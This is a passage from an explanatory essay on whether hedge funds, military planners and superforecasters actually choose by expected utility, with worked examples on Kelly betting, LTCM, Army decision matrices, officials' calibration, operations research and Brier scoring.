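Because the software can produce extreme portfolios, funds also limit borrowing, the size of each position and possible losses. These limits can affect the choice of portfolio more than the objective does. Thorp describes a company that asked for an optimal portfolio in 1997. Using 63 months of data, his colleague Art Quaife calculated that the company should hold investments worth 20 times its capital, with the largest share in an index fund. Thorp thought it would be foolish to follow this recommendation, since the estimates were uncertain and prices can jump. Under the broker's limit on borrowing, the best portfolio was worth twice the company's capital and contained no index fund.

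Limits on the probability of a large loss can violate the independence axiom. Imagine a fund that forbids any trade with more than a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million. A trade with a 98.5 percent chance of gaining $1 million and a 1.5 percent chance of losing $10 million is worth $835,000 on average, but the fund must turn it down. Now suppose the trade goes ahead only if a merger wins approval, which has a 50 percent chance. The chance of losing $10 million is now 0.75 percent, so the fund takes the trade. The fund's preference has reversed even though trading and not trading were both changed in the same way, by adding a 50 percent chance that nothing happens, and the axiom rules out such a reversal.

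Another common rule is to cut positions after a fund falls from its highest value. Suppose two funds each have $90 million and the same forecasts, but one has fallen from $100 million and the other has risen from $80 million. The rule requires only the first to sell. This is reference dependence, because the decision depends on the fund's past peak as well as its current wealth and prospects. The rule makes funds more cautious after losses, whereas many traders and poker players become bolder.

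A firm may still have good reasons for such rules. Software puts the most money into the investments with the most favorable forecasts, which often have the largest errors. Clients may withdraw their money after a loss, and traders paid a share of profits may want more risk than the firm does. A firm that accounts for these problems might maximize its own expected utility by limiting the bets its software can make. An outsider who can't see the firm's reasoning can't tell whether its limits come from such a calculation or from habit and fear.

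### People and the machine

People can overrule the software. XYZ's board received Quaife's recommendation in August 1997 and did nothing until October, when it sold some shares and kept the money in cash. By March 1998 the company had gained 73.5 percent, while the recommended portfolio would have gained 117.6 percent even without further adjustment. This is only weak evidence against overruling a model, because both recommended stocks rose by about 60 percent, and Thorp acknowledges the cost was much larger than anyone should have expected.

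In *Quants on the Job*, part of the book *Red-Blooded Risk*, a practitioner recalls keeping careful records of the bets traders made by judgment. Even the best traders bet more when they were wrong than when they were right. They almost always bet less than the Kelly amount, but occasionally made bets too large for any reasonable theory to justify. Caution or fear of losing their jobs could explain why they bet less than Kelly, but not why they bet more on the trades they got wrong.

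A case brought by the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives a rare view inside Two Sigma, a quantitative firm that manages more than $60 billion. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that the firm had repaid clients $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties for failing to address known weaknesses in its investment models. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a law firm's summary of the case, reports that one employee made dozens of unauthorized changes to model settings between 2021 and 2023, affecting 14 live trading models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others made more than $400 million in unintended gains. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), the firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The models presumably kept optimizing consistently after each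 change, but with settings the firm had not approved.

Evidence that Kelly betting itself makes funds successful is weak. Ziemba reports that in 1992 he taught the approach to Jim Simons, whose Medallion fund was arguably the most successful hedge fund in the world. He also says that Warren Buffett and George Soros behave like Kelly investors because they hold a few very large positions, but investors may concentrate their money because they are confident. Thorp reports that his own funds earned about 20 percent a year for 28 years with a volatility of only 6 percent. Given those figures and a 6 percent return on cash, full Kelly betting would have required positions more than thirty times as large. So borrowing limits, caution or a shortage of good trades must have determined the overall size of his bets, and his skill in finding favorable bets probably explains most of his success.

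Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) shows what can happen when sophisticated people bet too much. Nobel Prize-winning economists, including Merton, and famous Wall Street traders devised its strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that the fund began 1998 with about $4.8 billion in capital. By September it needed a rescue by 14 banks, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped to arrange. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) attributes the crisis to extraordinary levels of borrowing, which investors and lenders failed to restrain. Most hedge funds that reported to regulators then held less than $2 of assets for each dollar of capital,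 but a few held more than $30. At that level, a 3.3 percent fall in the value of its assets wipes out a fund.

A common explanation for LTCM's losses is that its positions, which had seemed largely unrelated, lost money together after Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998. Twenty unrelated positions, each with a volatility of 1 percent of capital, have a combined volatility of about 4.5 percent, or 20 percent if they all move together. A fund that relied on the lower figure could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still bet several times too much, because the axioms don't require its probabilities to be accurate. Heavy borrowing also breaks the Kelly criterion's assumption that the bettor can keep betting after a loss. When prices fall, lenders immediately demand more collateral, so a fund may have to sell while prices are low, even if its forecasts eventually prove right.

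## Do military planners choose by expected utility?

Military planners rarely choose by expected utility. When they have enough time, US Army staffs compare plans on weighted criteria, often by ranking the plans, while commanders under pressure mostly take the first workable option they recognize. Armies lack a common unit, like a trading firm's money, for weighing a bridge against the lives of soldiers and nearby civilians. In war, explicit maximization has worked best on narrow problems with a measurable aim, such as getting merchant ships across the Atlantic.

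### The Army's seven steps

The *military decision-making process* (MDMP) is the procedure by which US Army staffs turn an order from a higher headquarters into a plan of their own. According to *Unraveling the Interplay Between Self-efficacy and Decision-making in Military Contexts*, a review of research, it grew out of the Army's much older "estimate of the situation". The review also places it among the postwar models that rest on economic theories of utility maximization, which assume that planners are rational and know all the significant options. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven steps, and current doctrine keeps them:

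1. *Receipt of mission*: an order arrives, and the staff collects maps and reports and divides up the available time.
2. *Mission analysis*: the staff works out what the unit must achieve, what stands in its way and what it has to assume.
3. *Course of action development*: planners draft several different plans, known as courses of action.
4. *Course of action analysis*: the staff wargames each plan, working through the enemy's likely reaction to each move and the unit's answer to it.
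5. *Course of action comparison*: planners score the plans against a set of criteria.
6. *Course of action approval*: the commander picks a plan, changes one or sends the staff back to work.
7. *Orders production, dissemination and transition*: the staff writes up the chosen plan and hands it to the people who will carry it out.

For the fifth step, staffs commonly fill in a decision matrix like the example in *ATP 5-0.2-1*, an Army reference guide. In a typical version, they rank the plans on each criterion, multiply each rank by the criterion's weight and add up the results. The plan with the lowest total ranks first, though the commander may still prefer another.

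The comparison doesn't always determine which plan is chosen. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) draws on his experience teaching the process to describe staffs that develop the plan their commander has already asked for, plus two "throwaways". He thinks this wastes an opportunity, because a sound plan that loses the comparison can serve as a backup or a believable deception. Lack of time is another obstacle. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook, reports that planning time is often extremely short, both in training and in real operations, and that units then often omit steps.

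### What weighted ranks leave out

A staff that has to take a bridge might compare two plans by their chance of success and expected casualties, giving success a weight of 3 and casualties a weight of 2.

| Plan | Chance of taking the bridge | Expected casualties | Weighted ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 62% (rank 1) | 60 (rank 2) | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| South | 60% (rank 2) | 20 (rank 1) | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 |

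The matrix favors North. To calculate expected utility, the staff also needs to know how much the bridge matters compared with casualties. Say the commander would accept up to 200 casualties to turn certain failure into certain success, and minds each casualty equally. With one point per casualty, the bridge is worth 200 points, so

- North is worth 0.62 × 200 − 60 = 64 points
- South is worth 0.60 × 200 − 20 = 100 points

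and South is clearly better. North would be the right choice only if the bridge were worth more than 2,000 casualties.

Ranking the plans discards the size of each difference. North's advantage of two percentage points counts as one rank, and so does South's advantage of 40 casualties. The weights can't correct this, because they set how much a rank on one criterion counts against a rank on another, not how many lives a bridge is worth. Ranking by averages also hides how much the results could vary. A plan that always results in 20 casualties gets the same rank as one with a one in ten chance of 200 casualties and otherwise none.

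Adding a plan nobody would choose can even reverse the result. Suppose the staff adds East, which has a 55 percent chance of success and 50 expected casualties. East is worse than South on both counts, but it pushes North down to third place on casualties. That raises North's total to 9, while South stays at 8 and now wins. An expected utility maximizer's choice between North and South can't depend on whether East is on the list.

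Brender proposes a version of the process that keeps more information. Planners first rate every risk by its likelihood and severity, which resembles calculating expected loss, though they use categories such as "frequently" and "catastrophic" rather than numbers. They then use the two to four greatest risks as criteria and measure how much each plan reduces them. In his example, shelling would suppress the enemy's air defenses for 60 minutes and a deception for only 30. If planners record the minutes, they can see that shelling works for twice as long, which they could not tell from ranks of first and second. They still have to decide how many minutes are worth one casualty, and Brender leaves most of the weighting to their discretion.

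### Commanders who take the first workable option

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions and developed a different account of how experienced people choose, the *recognition-primed decision* model. In this model, a commander recognizes a situation as a familiar kind and so has a sense of what matters, what will happen next and what people usually do. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action, and if it doesn't seem to work, adjusts it or turns to the next action that comes to mind. The commander therefore considers options one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough. Klein (2008) recalls that several researchers, working separately, concluded that people were not generating and comparing options.

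Interest in such research grew after 1988, when the captain of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner he mistook for an attacking fighter. Kaempf and colleagues studied how captains and their tactical action officers make decisions in a warship's command center. When these officers assessed a situation, 87 percent of their information exchanges involved matching events to something they had seen before, and another 12 percent involved constructing a story to explain what was happening. When they chose a response, they recognized an applicable tactic from the rules of engagement 94 percent of the time, and used other methods, including comparing options, at most 6 percent of the time.

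However, interviews after the event may miss deliberation, because an officer who spent three seconds rejecting an alternative may not remember doing so. Researchers also have to classify remarks such as "I thought about turning away, but we were too close", which could mean that the officer compared two options or that he rejected one before considering the next. Still, the leaders in Klein's studies typically deliberated for less than a minute, which is too short to work through a decision matrix. The naval officers' high figure partly reflects comparisons made earlier by the people who wrote the rules of engagement.

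Taking the first workable option can be consistent with maximizing expected utility, because delay can lower the chance of success. Suppose a captain's first idea has a 70 percent chance of success, and a minute of comparison would turn up one with an 80 percent chance. If that minute lowers every option's chance by 15 percentage points, the better idea would have only a 65 percent chance, so the captain should act at once. A commander whose first idea is usually the best will also choose much as a maximizer would, without calculating anything. Whether first ideas are that good depends on the commander's practice and feedback.

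The main error of the *Vincennes*'s captain was mistaking the airliner for an enemy fighter about to attack. Firing would have been defensible if he had been right, so comparing more options would not necessarily have saved the airliner.

Formal aids don't always improve military choices either. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (1996), Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues gave some participants in a tactical exercise tools for interpreting intelligence and wargaming. The tools helped individuals assess the situation more accurately, without significantly slowing them down. But groups that had the tools tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed.

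### Officers' attitudes to risk

Officers' willingness to take risks depends on what is at stake. *Risk, Decision Frames, and Experience* (Hayden and Thomas, 1982) surveyed about 300 US Army officers on decisions in combat, finance and their own careers. The officers were more willing to take risks in combat than in finance, and senior officers tended to be bolder than junior ones. Hayden and Thomas suggest that senior officers may be bolder because the Army promotes risk-takers. Officers might also become bolder with experience, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

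These results don't show that the officers violated expected utility, because utility can curve differently for different goods, so a person can be cautious with money and bold with ground or ammunition. Prospect theory could explain the difference between combat and finance if officers think of combat mainly as a matter of losses, which people often gamble to avoid. But it doesn't fit the results neatly, since it explains attitudes to risk by gains and losses and doesn't address rank. Younger people at the start of a military career seem cautious in general. *Risk preferences in future military leaders* found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were risk-averse on average across several kinds of hypothetical choice.

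Leddo and colleagues adapted prospect theory to military decisions by moving the reference point from the status quo to the goal. Suppose a commander is ordered to delay an enemy for 48 hours. One plan would certainly delay the enemy for 36 hours, and another has an even chance of a 60-hour or a 10-hour delay. Prospect theory usually predicts that people will prefer the certain 36 hours, because both plans bring only gains compared with the present. But if the commander measures outcomes from the 48-hour goal, 36 hours is a loss, and only the gamble offers a chance of avoiding one. Their first experiment, which used choices in tactical and non-tactical situations, strongly supported the adapted theory.

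The commander who gambles here may also be maximizing expected utility. If reinforcements will arrive after exactly 48 hours and any shorter delay is useless, the first plan has no chance of success and the second has a 50 percent chance. The same reasoning doesn't justify a poker player who gambles to reach a target of $300 for the evening, since $299 buys almost as much as $300. To judge the commander's choice, we therefore need to know whether the 48-hour goal reflects a real threshold or is an arbitrary number in an order.

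Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, tested whether losing a war makes people more willing to take drastic action. In two experiments, military officers and defense civilians decided whether to approve an attack that was likely to harm civilians. Roblyer varied the value of the target, the estimated number of civilian casualties and whether the participants' side was winning or losing. Support for the attack rose with the value of the target and fell as estimated casualties rose. When both were high, participants on the losing side were more willing to attack than those on the winning side and gave less weight to the harm. Roblyer then analyzed attacks that Israeli officials had approved during six years of the second Intifada and found the same effect of winning and losing.

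This resembles the break-even effect in poker, but the losing side may have a better reason than the poker player. Destroying a command post might raise a losing side's chance of victory from 40 to 50 percent, but a winning side's only from 95 to 97 percent. An expected utility maximizer could consistently accept a given number of civilian deaths in the first case and refuse the same number in the second. Even participants who had learned that the target was highly valuable may have inferred that destroying it would help a losing side more. The effect appeared in the hardest dilemmas, which fits both explanations, since a modest change in attitude would reverse only close decisions.

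### How accurate are officials' probabilities?

An expected utility calculation is only as good as its probabilities, and national security officials' first guesses at probabilities are poor. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, all studying at four military colleges. They estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Only 57 percent of the statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

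Overconfidence like this makes bad operations look good. Suppose an operation gains one unit of value if it succeeds and loses three if it fails. An official who is 90 percent sure of success expects an average gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. If such operations succeed only 57 percent of the time, the average result is a loss of 0.72.

Friedman also calculated each official's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 percent of them would have scored better by moving every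 answer closer to 50 percent. Some participants first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

The officials' answers were incoherent as well as inaccurate. For one set of questions, Friedman randomly gave half of the participants a statement and the other half its opposite. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent, but overall they added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 for 244 of the 280 questions. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a bookmaker could have made a Dutch book against the two groups, which is a set of bets that would lose them money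 between them whichever statement was true.

Intelligence analysts' written forecasts look much better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit produced between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this by changing every 75 percent to 90 percent, every 90 percent to 100 percent, and the low probabilities in a similar way, which reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities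 and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Friedman's finding and the Canadian one can both be true because they concern different kinds of judgment. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects, alone, with little effort and without having to justify their answers afterward. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialized in, consulted other experts and had to defend every forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious. An analyst who gives a 75 percent chance to something that then happens will rarely get into trouble, but one who calls an event certain may have to explain why it never occurred.

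The analysts may also have had easier questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts received nearly perfect scores and that 59 percent looked less than six months ahead. Short-range forecasts can be easy, such as predicting that two countries at peace will still be at peace in a few months. Experts rated the difficulty of the questions only after the outcomes were known, when many events look more predictable than they were. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 more forecasts and again found good calibration but too little confidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. For example, the forecasts that reports presented as their key judgments were just as accurate as the rest.

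Careful review doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which go through extensive review. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

A sound probability estimate can also fail to reach the person who needs it. The Canadian unit left the numbers out of its finished reports, so policymakers saw only the words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". Their staff had put the odds at about 30 percent. The general who wrote the report expected readers to understand "fair" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

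### Where maximization worked

During the Second World War, scientists working for the British and American forces treated some military problems as maximization problems, often successfully, in a field that became known as *operations research*. One of the field's best-known results came from the physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues, who studied Atlantic convoys. The British Admiralty had preferred small convoys, but they found that large ones lost less than half the percentage of their ships that small ones did. Submarines sank about the same number of ships per attack whatever the convoy's size, and a large convoy wasn't much easier to find than a small one. If each attack sinks four ships, two convoys of 40 that are each attacked once lose eight ships in total, while a single convoy of 80 attacked once loses four. Large convoys also have less perimeter per ship for escorts to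 guard, because doubling the number of ships at the same spacing lengthens the perimeter by only about 41 percent.

Searching for submarines was another such problem, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed much of the theory for the US Navy. An aircraft that searches an area more or less at random will cover some parts twice before it reaches others, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. If the area takes ten hours to cover once, the chance of finding a submarine there within t hours is about 1 − e^(−t/10). Now suppose a submarine has a 70 percent chance of being in one area and a 30 percent chance of being in another of the same size, and there are 30 hours of flying time. The planner has to divide the hours between t₁ and t₂ to maximize

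0.7 × (1 − e^(−t₁/10)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−t₂/10))

The best plan starts with about 8.5 hours in the likelier area. If the aircraft has found nothing by then, the submarine is equally likely to be in either area, so the planner divides the remaining time equally. The likelier area gets about 19 hours and the other about 11, for an 80 percent chance of finding the submarine. Spending all 30 hours in the likelier area would give a 67 percent chance, and an equal split from the start would give 78 percent.

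Only two outcomes count here, as in the four-card poker game with its single $50 prize, so the plan with the highest probability of success also has the highest expected utility. Planners can therefore choose it without deciding how much a submarine is worth. They also had plenty of data, because similar voyages and searches happened often.

Even then, the scientists had to choose the right measure. Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships were meant to save the ships, and by that measure they were well worth having. Ships that fired back were much less likely to be sunk, because gunfire spoiled the attackers' aim. The guns seemed a waste when judged by the share of attacking planes they shot down, which was small.

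### Putting a bridge and a life on one scale

Most decisions in war involve several aims, with no agreed way to weigh one against another. A commander who approves an airstrike weighs a military gain against the lives of soldiers and civilians. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, but it does not define "excessive" numerically.

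The value of a military gain is also hard to estimate because, unlike the number of chips won in a poker hand, it depends on what happens later. A captured bridge may be decisive if the army crosses it the next day, but worthless if the enemy has already withdrawn or destroys the next bridge. To assign the bridge a utility, a staff would have to predict the whole campaign, including the moves of an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable.

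Planners may respond by counting only what they can measure. Brender recommends leaving out the enemy's resolve and public sentiment, which he considers real but impossible to quantify, and concentrating on troops, vehicles, fuel and the like. This makes plans easier to compare, but it may lead planners to favor a plan that destroys many tanks even if it turns the population against the army.

People within one government may disagree about the scale too. *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict* (Winger, 2017) discusses the 1976 crisis in which North Korean soldiers killed two American officers during a dispute over trimming a tree in the demilitarized zone. Winger argues that civilian and military leaders can judge the same crisis from different reference points because they have different responsibilities, and so recommend different policies. Each leader might have consistent preferences,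 while the government's decisions depend on whose view prevails that day.

Even when a staff never states a rate of exchange between casualties and success, its choices imply limits on that rate. A staff that chooses South over North gives up two percentage points of success to spare 40 people. Suppose another staff in the same army, attacking an equally valuable bridge, accepts 40 extra casualties to gain one percentage point. If both staffs had chosen the other way, the army would have gained a percentage point of success overall with the same number of casualties. An expected utility maximizer would never miss such an improvement, but to spot it, someone has to compare the two decisions and know that the bridges are equally valuable.

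## How coherent are the probability judgments of superforecasters?

The officials in Friedman's survey were overconfident, and their answers to opposite questions didn't add up to 100 percent. *Superforecasters*, the most accurate volunteers in a series of forecasting tournaments, are also more coherent than most people, but far from perfectly coherent. On five textbook probability problems, they were right much more often than other forecasters or undergraduates, but on three of the five, most of them still gave a wrong answer. Their record is evidence about the probabilities in expected utility theory, but very little evidence about whether their values and choices are consistent.

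### Picking the top 2 percent

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. It also reports that the project's methods produced forecasts about 30 percent more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information.

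At the end of each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the first year there were about 60 of them out of 2,800 volunteers, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Any group chosen this way will include some people who were just lucky, and they should be less accurate the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper by Mellers, Tetlock and others, reports no such decline in either of the next two years. But the superforecasters also got better teammates at the same time, which may have hidden some decline.

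### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The tournaments used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 75 percent on the correct answer and 25 percent on the other, for a score of (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. For yes-or-no questions, this score is twice the version Friedman used, so both rank forecasters in the same order.

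Now take someone who believes that an event has probability p but reports r. In the simpler version, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. So the forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.22 for reporting 80 and 0.30 for reporting 100.

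The score also penalizes incoherence. The man who gives both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in the original version whatever the weather, while anyone who gives each a 50 percent chance scores 0.50. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better however things turn out. As with a Dutch book, incoherence guarantees a loss, but the loss in this example is only 0.02, so a forecaster can be somewhat incoherent and still score well.

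When only first place wins a prize, forecasters can improve their chances by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. Suppose ten forecasters are tied with one question left, and all of them believe the event is 90 percent likely. If nine report 90 percent and the tenth reports 100 percent, the tenth has a 90 percent chance of winning outright, and the tenth's expected penalty rises only from 0.09 to 0.10. For a forecaster who cares only about winning, exaggerating maximizes expected utility, but the reported numbers no longer match the forecaster's beliefs.

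Something like this may have happened in the tournaments. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that superforecasters' average forecasts fell too low in roughly the last ten days before a question was settled. They suspect that top performers were trying too hard to keep their status, and so reported a zero chance of change with a week still left.

### Two surveys of coherence

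Most earlier studies had found only a weak link between accuracy and coherence. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, asked whether superforecasters, whom the project had selected purely for accuracy, would do well on coherence too. They ran two online surveys six months apart and compared three groups:

- *Superforecasters*: 173 in the first survey and 67 in the second.
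- *Regular forecasters*: 75 and 90 people from the same tournaments who had been less accurate, worked alone and received no training.
- *Undergraduates*: 92 and 186 students with no forecasting experience.

One task in the first survey was a spy game. Participants had intercepted a message from either the Red or the Blue team, sent in the Alpha code and at low frequency. They could look up two of four facts: how often Red used Alpha, how often Blue used Alpha, how often Red used low frequency, and how often Blue did. Only a matching pair, which gives both teams' rates for the same feature, is of any real use. Learning that Red uses Alpha 80 percent of the time isn't evidence for Red if Blue uses it just as often. Superforecasters chose a matching pair 41 percent of the time, regular forecasters 36 percent and undergraduates 32 percent. Choosing at random would give 33 percent. The superforecasters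 did better than chance by a barely significant margin, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

Two medical questions showed larger differences between the groups. In the first, a patient had one disease with probability 80 percent and another with probability 20 percent, and participants could order one of two tests. One test was more likely to come out positive for the more probable disease. The other was better because, given the stated probabilities, it would lead to the right treatment 90 percent of the time rather than 88. Among superforecasters, 77 percent chose the better test, compared with 63 percent of regular forecasters and 54 percent of undergraduates. In the second question, the available test was useless because no result could change which treatment was best. Among superforecasters, 71 percent declined it, compared with 63 percent of regular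 forecasters and 38 percent of undergraduates.

The second survey had five problems in which participants had to revise a probability in light of evidence. Mellers and colleagues accepted any answer within one percentage point of the right one.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer after a positive mammogram | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
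| Cracked engine part after a scanner flags it | 47.4% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which urn a black ball came from | 28.6% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Which jar a plain cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The mammogram problem is the best known. One percent of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. If a woman has it, the test is positive 80 percent of the time, and if she doesn't, it is positive 9.6 percent of the time. What is the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer? Imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of roughly 103 positive tests are real, and by Bayes' rule the answer is

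(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or 7.8 percent. People typically answer something close to 80 percent, because they ignore how rare the disease is. The HIV problem was the easiest, presumably because it supplied the counts directly: 10 people with the virus and 40 without it had tested positive, which leaves only the division of 10 by 50.

Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were about as far off as others who did. On the mammogram problem, they missed by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for undergraduates. Only one of ten such comparisons showed significantly smaller errors for superforecasters. More superforecasters knew Bayes' rule or thought to use it, but the rest had no better intuition about the answer than other people.

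The regular forecasters are a fairer comparison than the students, who were about 20 years old and hadn't finished their degrees. Only about half of the forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues invited to the second survey replied, and those who like puzzles may have been more willing to reply.

Participants in both surveys also reported what numbers they had in mind for phrases like "likely" and "almost certain". Superforecasters gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide on average, against 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. But all three groups interpreted the same phrase differently depending on the event it described, and to about the same degree.

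Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be a more unified thing than psychologists had thought. A combined score across all the tasks did correlate with being a superforecaster, at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, though the separate skills correlated with one another at only about 0.20. These are mostly differences between groups, so they leave open whether the more coherent superforecasters are also the more accurate ones. (Researchers have had some success in improving pooled forecasts by giving coherent forecasters more weight.)

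### Where the accuracy comes from

Intelligence helps, but its correlation with accuracy in the tournaments was only 0.23. The strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. Part of that link comes from the scoring method, which averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so an outdated forecast kept hurting the score of anyone who never revised it.

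Superforecasters also developed what Mellers and colleagues call *scope sensitivity*, which means adjusting a probability to the length of time, the region or the quantity in the question. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 15 percent chance of losing power within three months. If the risk is steady, the chance within six months is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. A forecaster who thinks only about how shaky the president looks may give the same figure for both periods. Scope sensitivity also requires frequent small updates. If the president is still in power after a month, the 28 percent should drop to about 24, even without any news.

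Superforecasters also made finer distinctions between probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 750,000 tournament forecasts to see how much less accurate they became. When they used the seven unequal categories that US intelligence agencies recommend, from "remote" to "almost certainly", superforecasters' average Brier score got 6.1 percent worse. With seven equal categories, it got 10.4 percent worse. Untrained individuals' scores got about half a percent worse in both cases. This suggests that the difference between a superforecaster's 80 percent and 83 percent is often informative.

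Some of the forecasters' skill came from the project's training and teamwork. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. Volunteers in teams beat those working alone four years in a row. Members of superforecaster teams were especially likely to share news and ask each other questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

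Satopää and colleagues tried to work out what all of this was improving. They split forecasting error into three parts, which they illustrate with a bet on whether two coin flips will both land heads. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should say 25 percent. If she then learns the first flip, she should move to 50 percent for heads or 0 for tails, and this movement reflects *information*. If she mistakes an unrelated flip for the first, she will make the same moves, but they will be *noise* because that flip has nothing to do with the outcome. If she wrongly thinks the coin favors heads, her forecasts will be too high on average, which is *bias*.

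Thirty days before questions were settled, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals (on the scale from 0 to 1). Satopää and colleagues estimate that about half of the improvement came from less noise, a third from less bias and the rest from more information. Even the training, which was designed to reduce biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters' lower noise is partly a result of selection, because noisy forecasters couldn't have qualified. The researchers also acknowledge that what looks like noise in their model may include systematic errors that it doesn't capture.

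Less noise should make a person more coherent as well as more accurate. If someone's answers to a question and its opposite each typically have a random error of 10 points, their sum will typically be about 14 points away from 100. Halving the noise would reduce that gap to about 7 points. However, the noise estimates are for whole groups, so some of the noise may be stable differences between people. For example, a forecaster who is always pessimistic about Africa adds noise to the group without contradicting themselves.

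### Linked questions and distant risks

Coherence requires a forecaster's answers to related questions to be consistent with one another. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 30 percent chance, and thinks an election has a 50 percent chance of going ahead with a ceasefire and a 10 percent chance without one, then they should give the election a 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 percent chance. The five problems in the second survey tested this kind of reasoning, but the researchers supplied the numbers. In a tournament, the forecaster must estimate all four probabilities, perhaps weeks apart, and the Brier score treats each question separately. Someone could solve the mammogram problem and still give the election a 35 percent chance. Solving textbook problems is therefore only indirect evidence that a forecaster's real forecasts are coherent.

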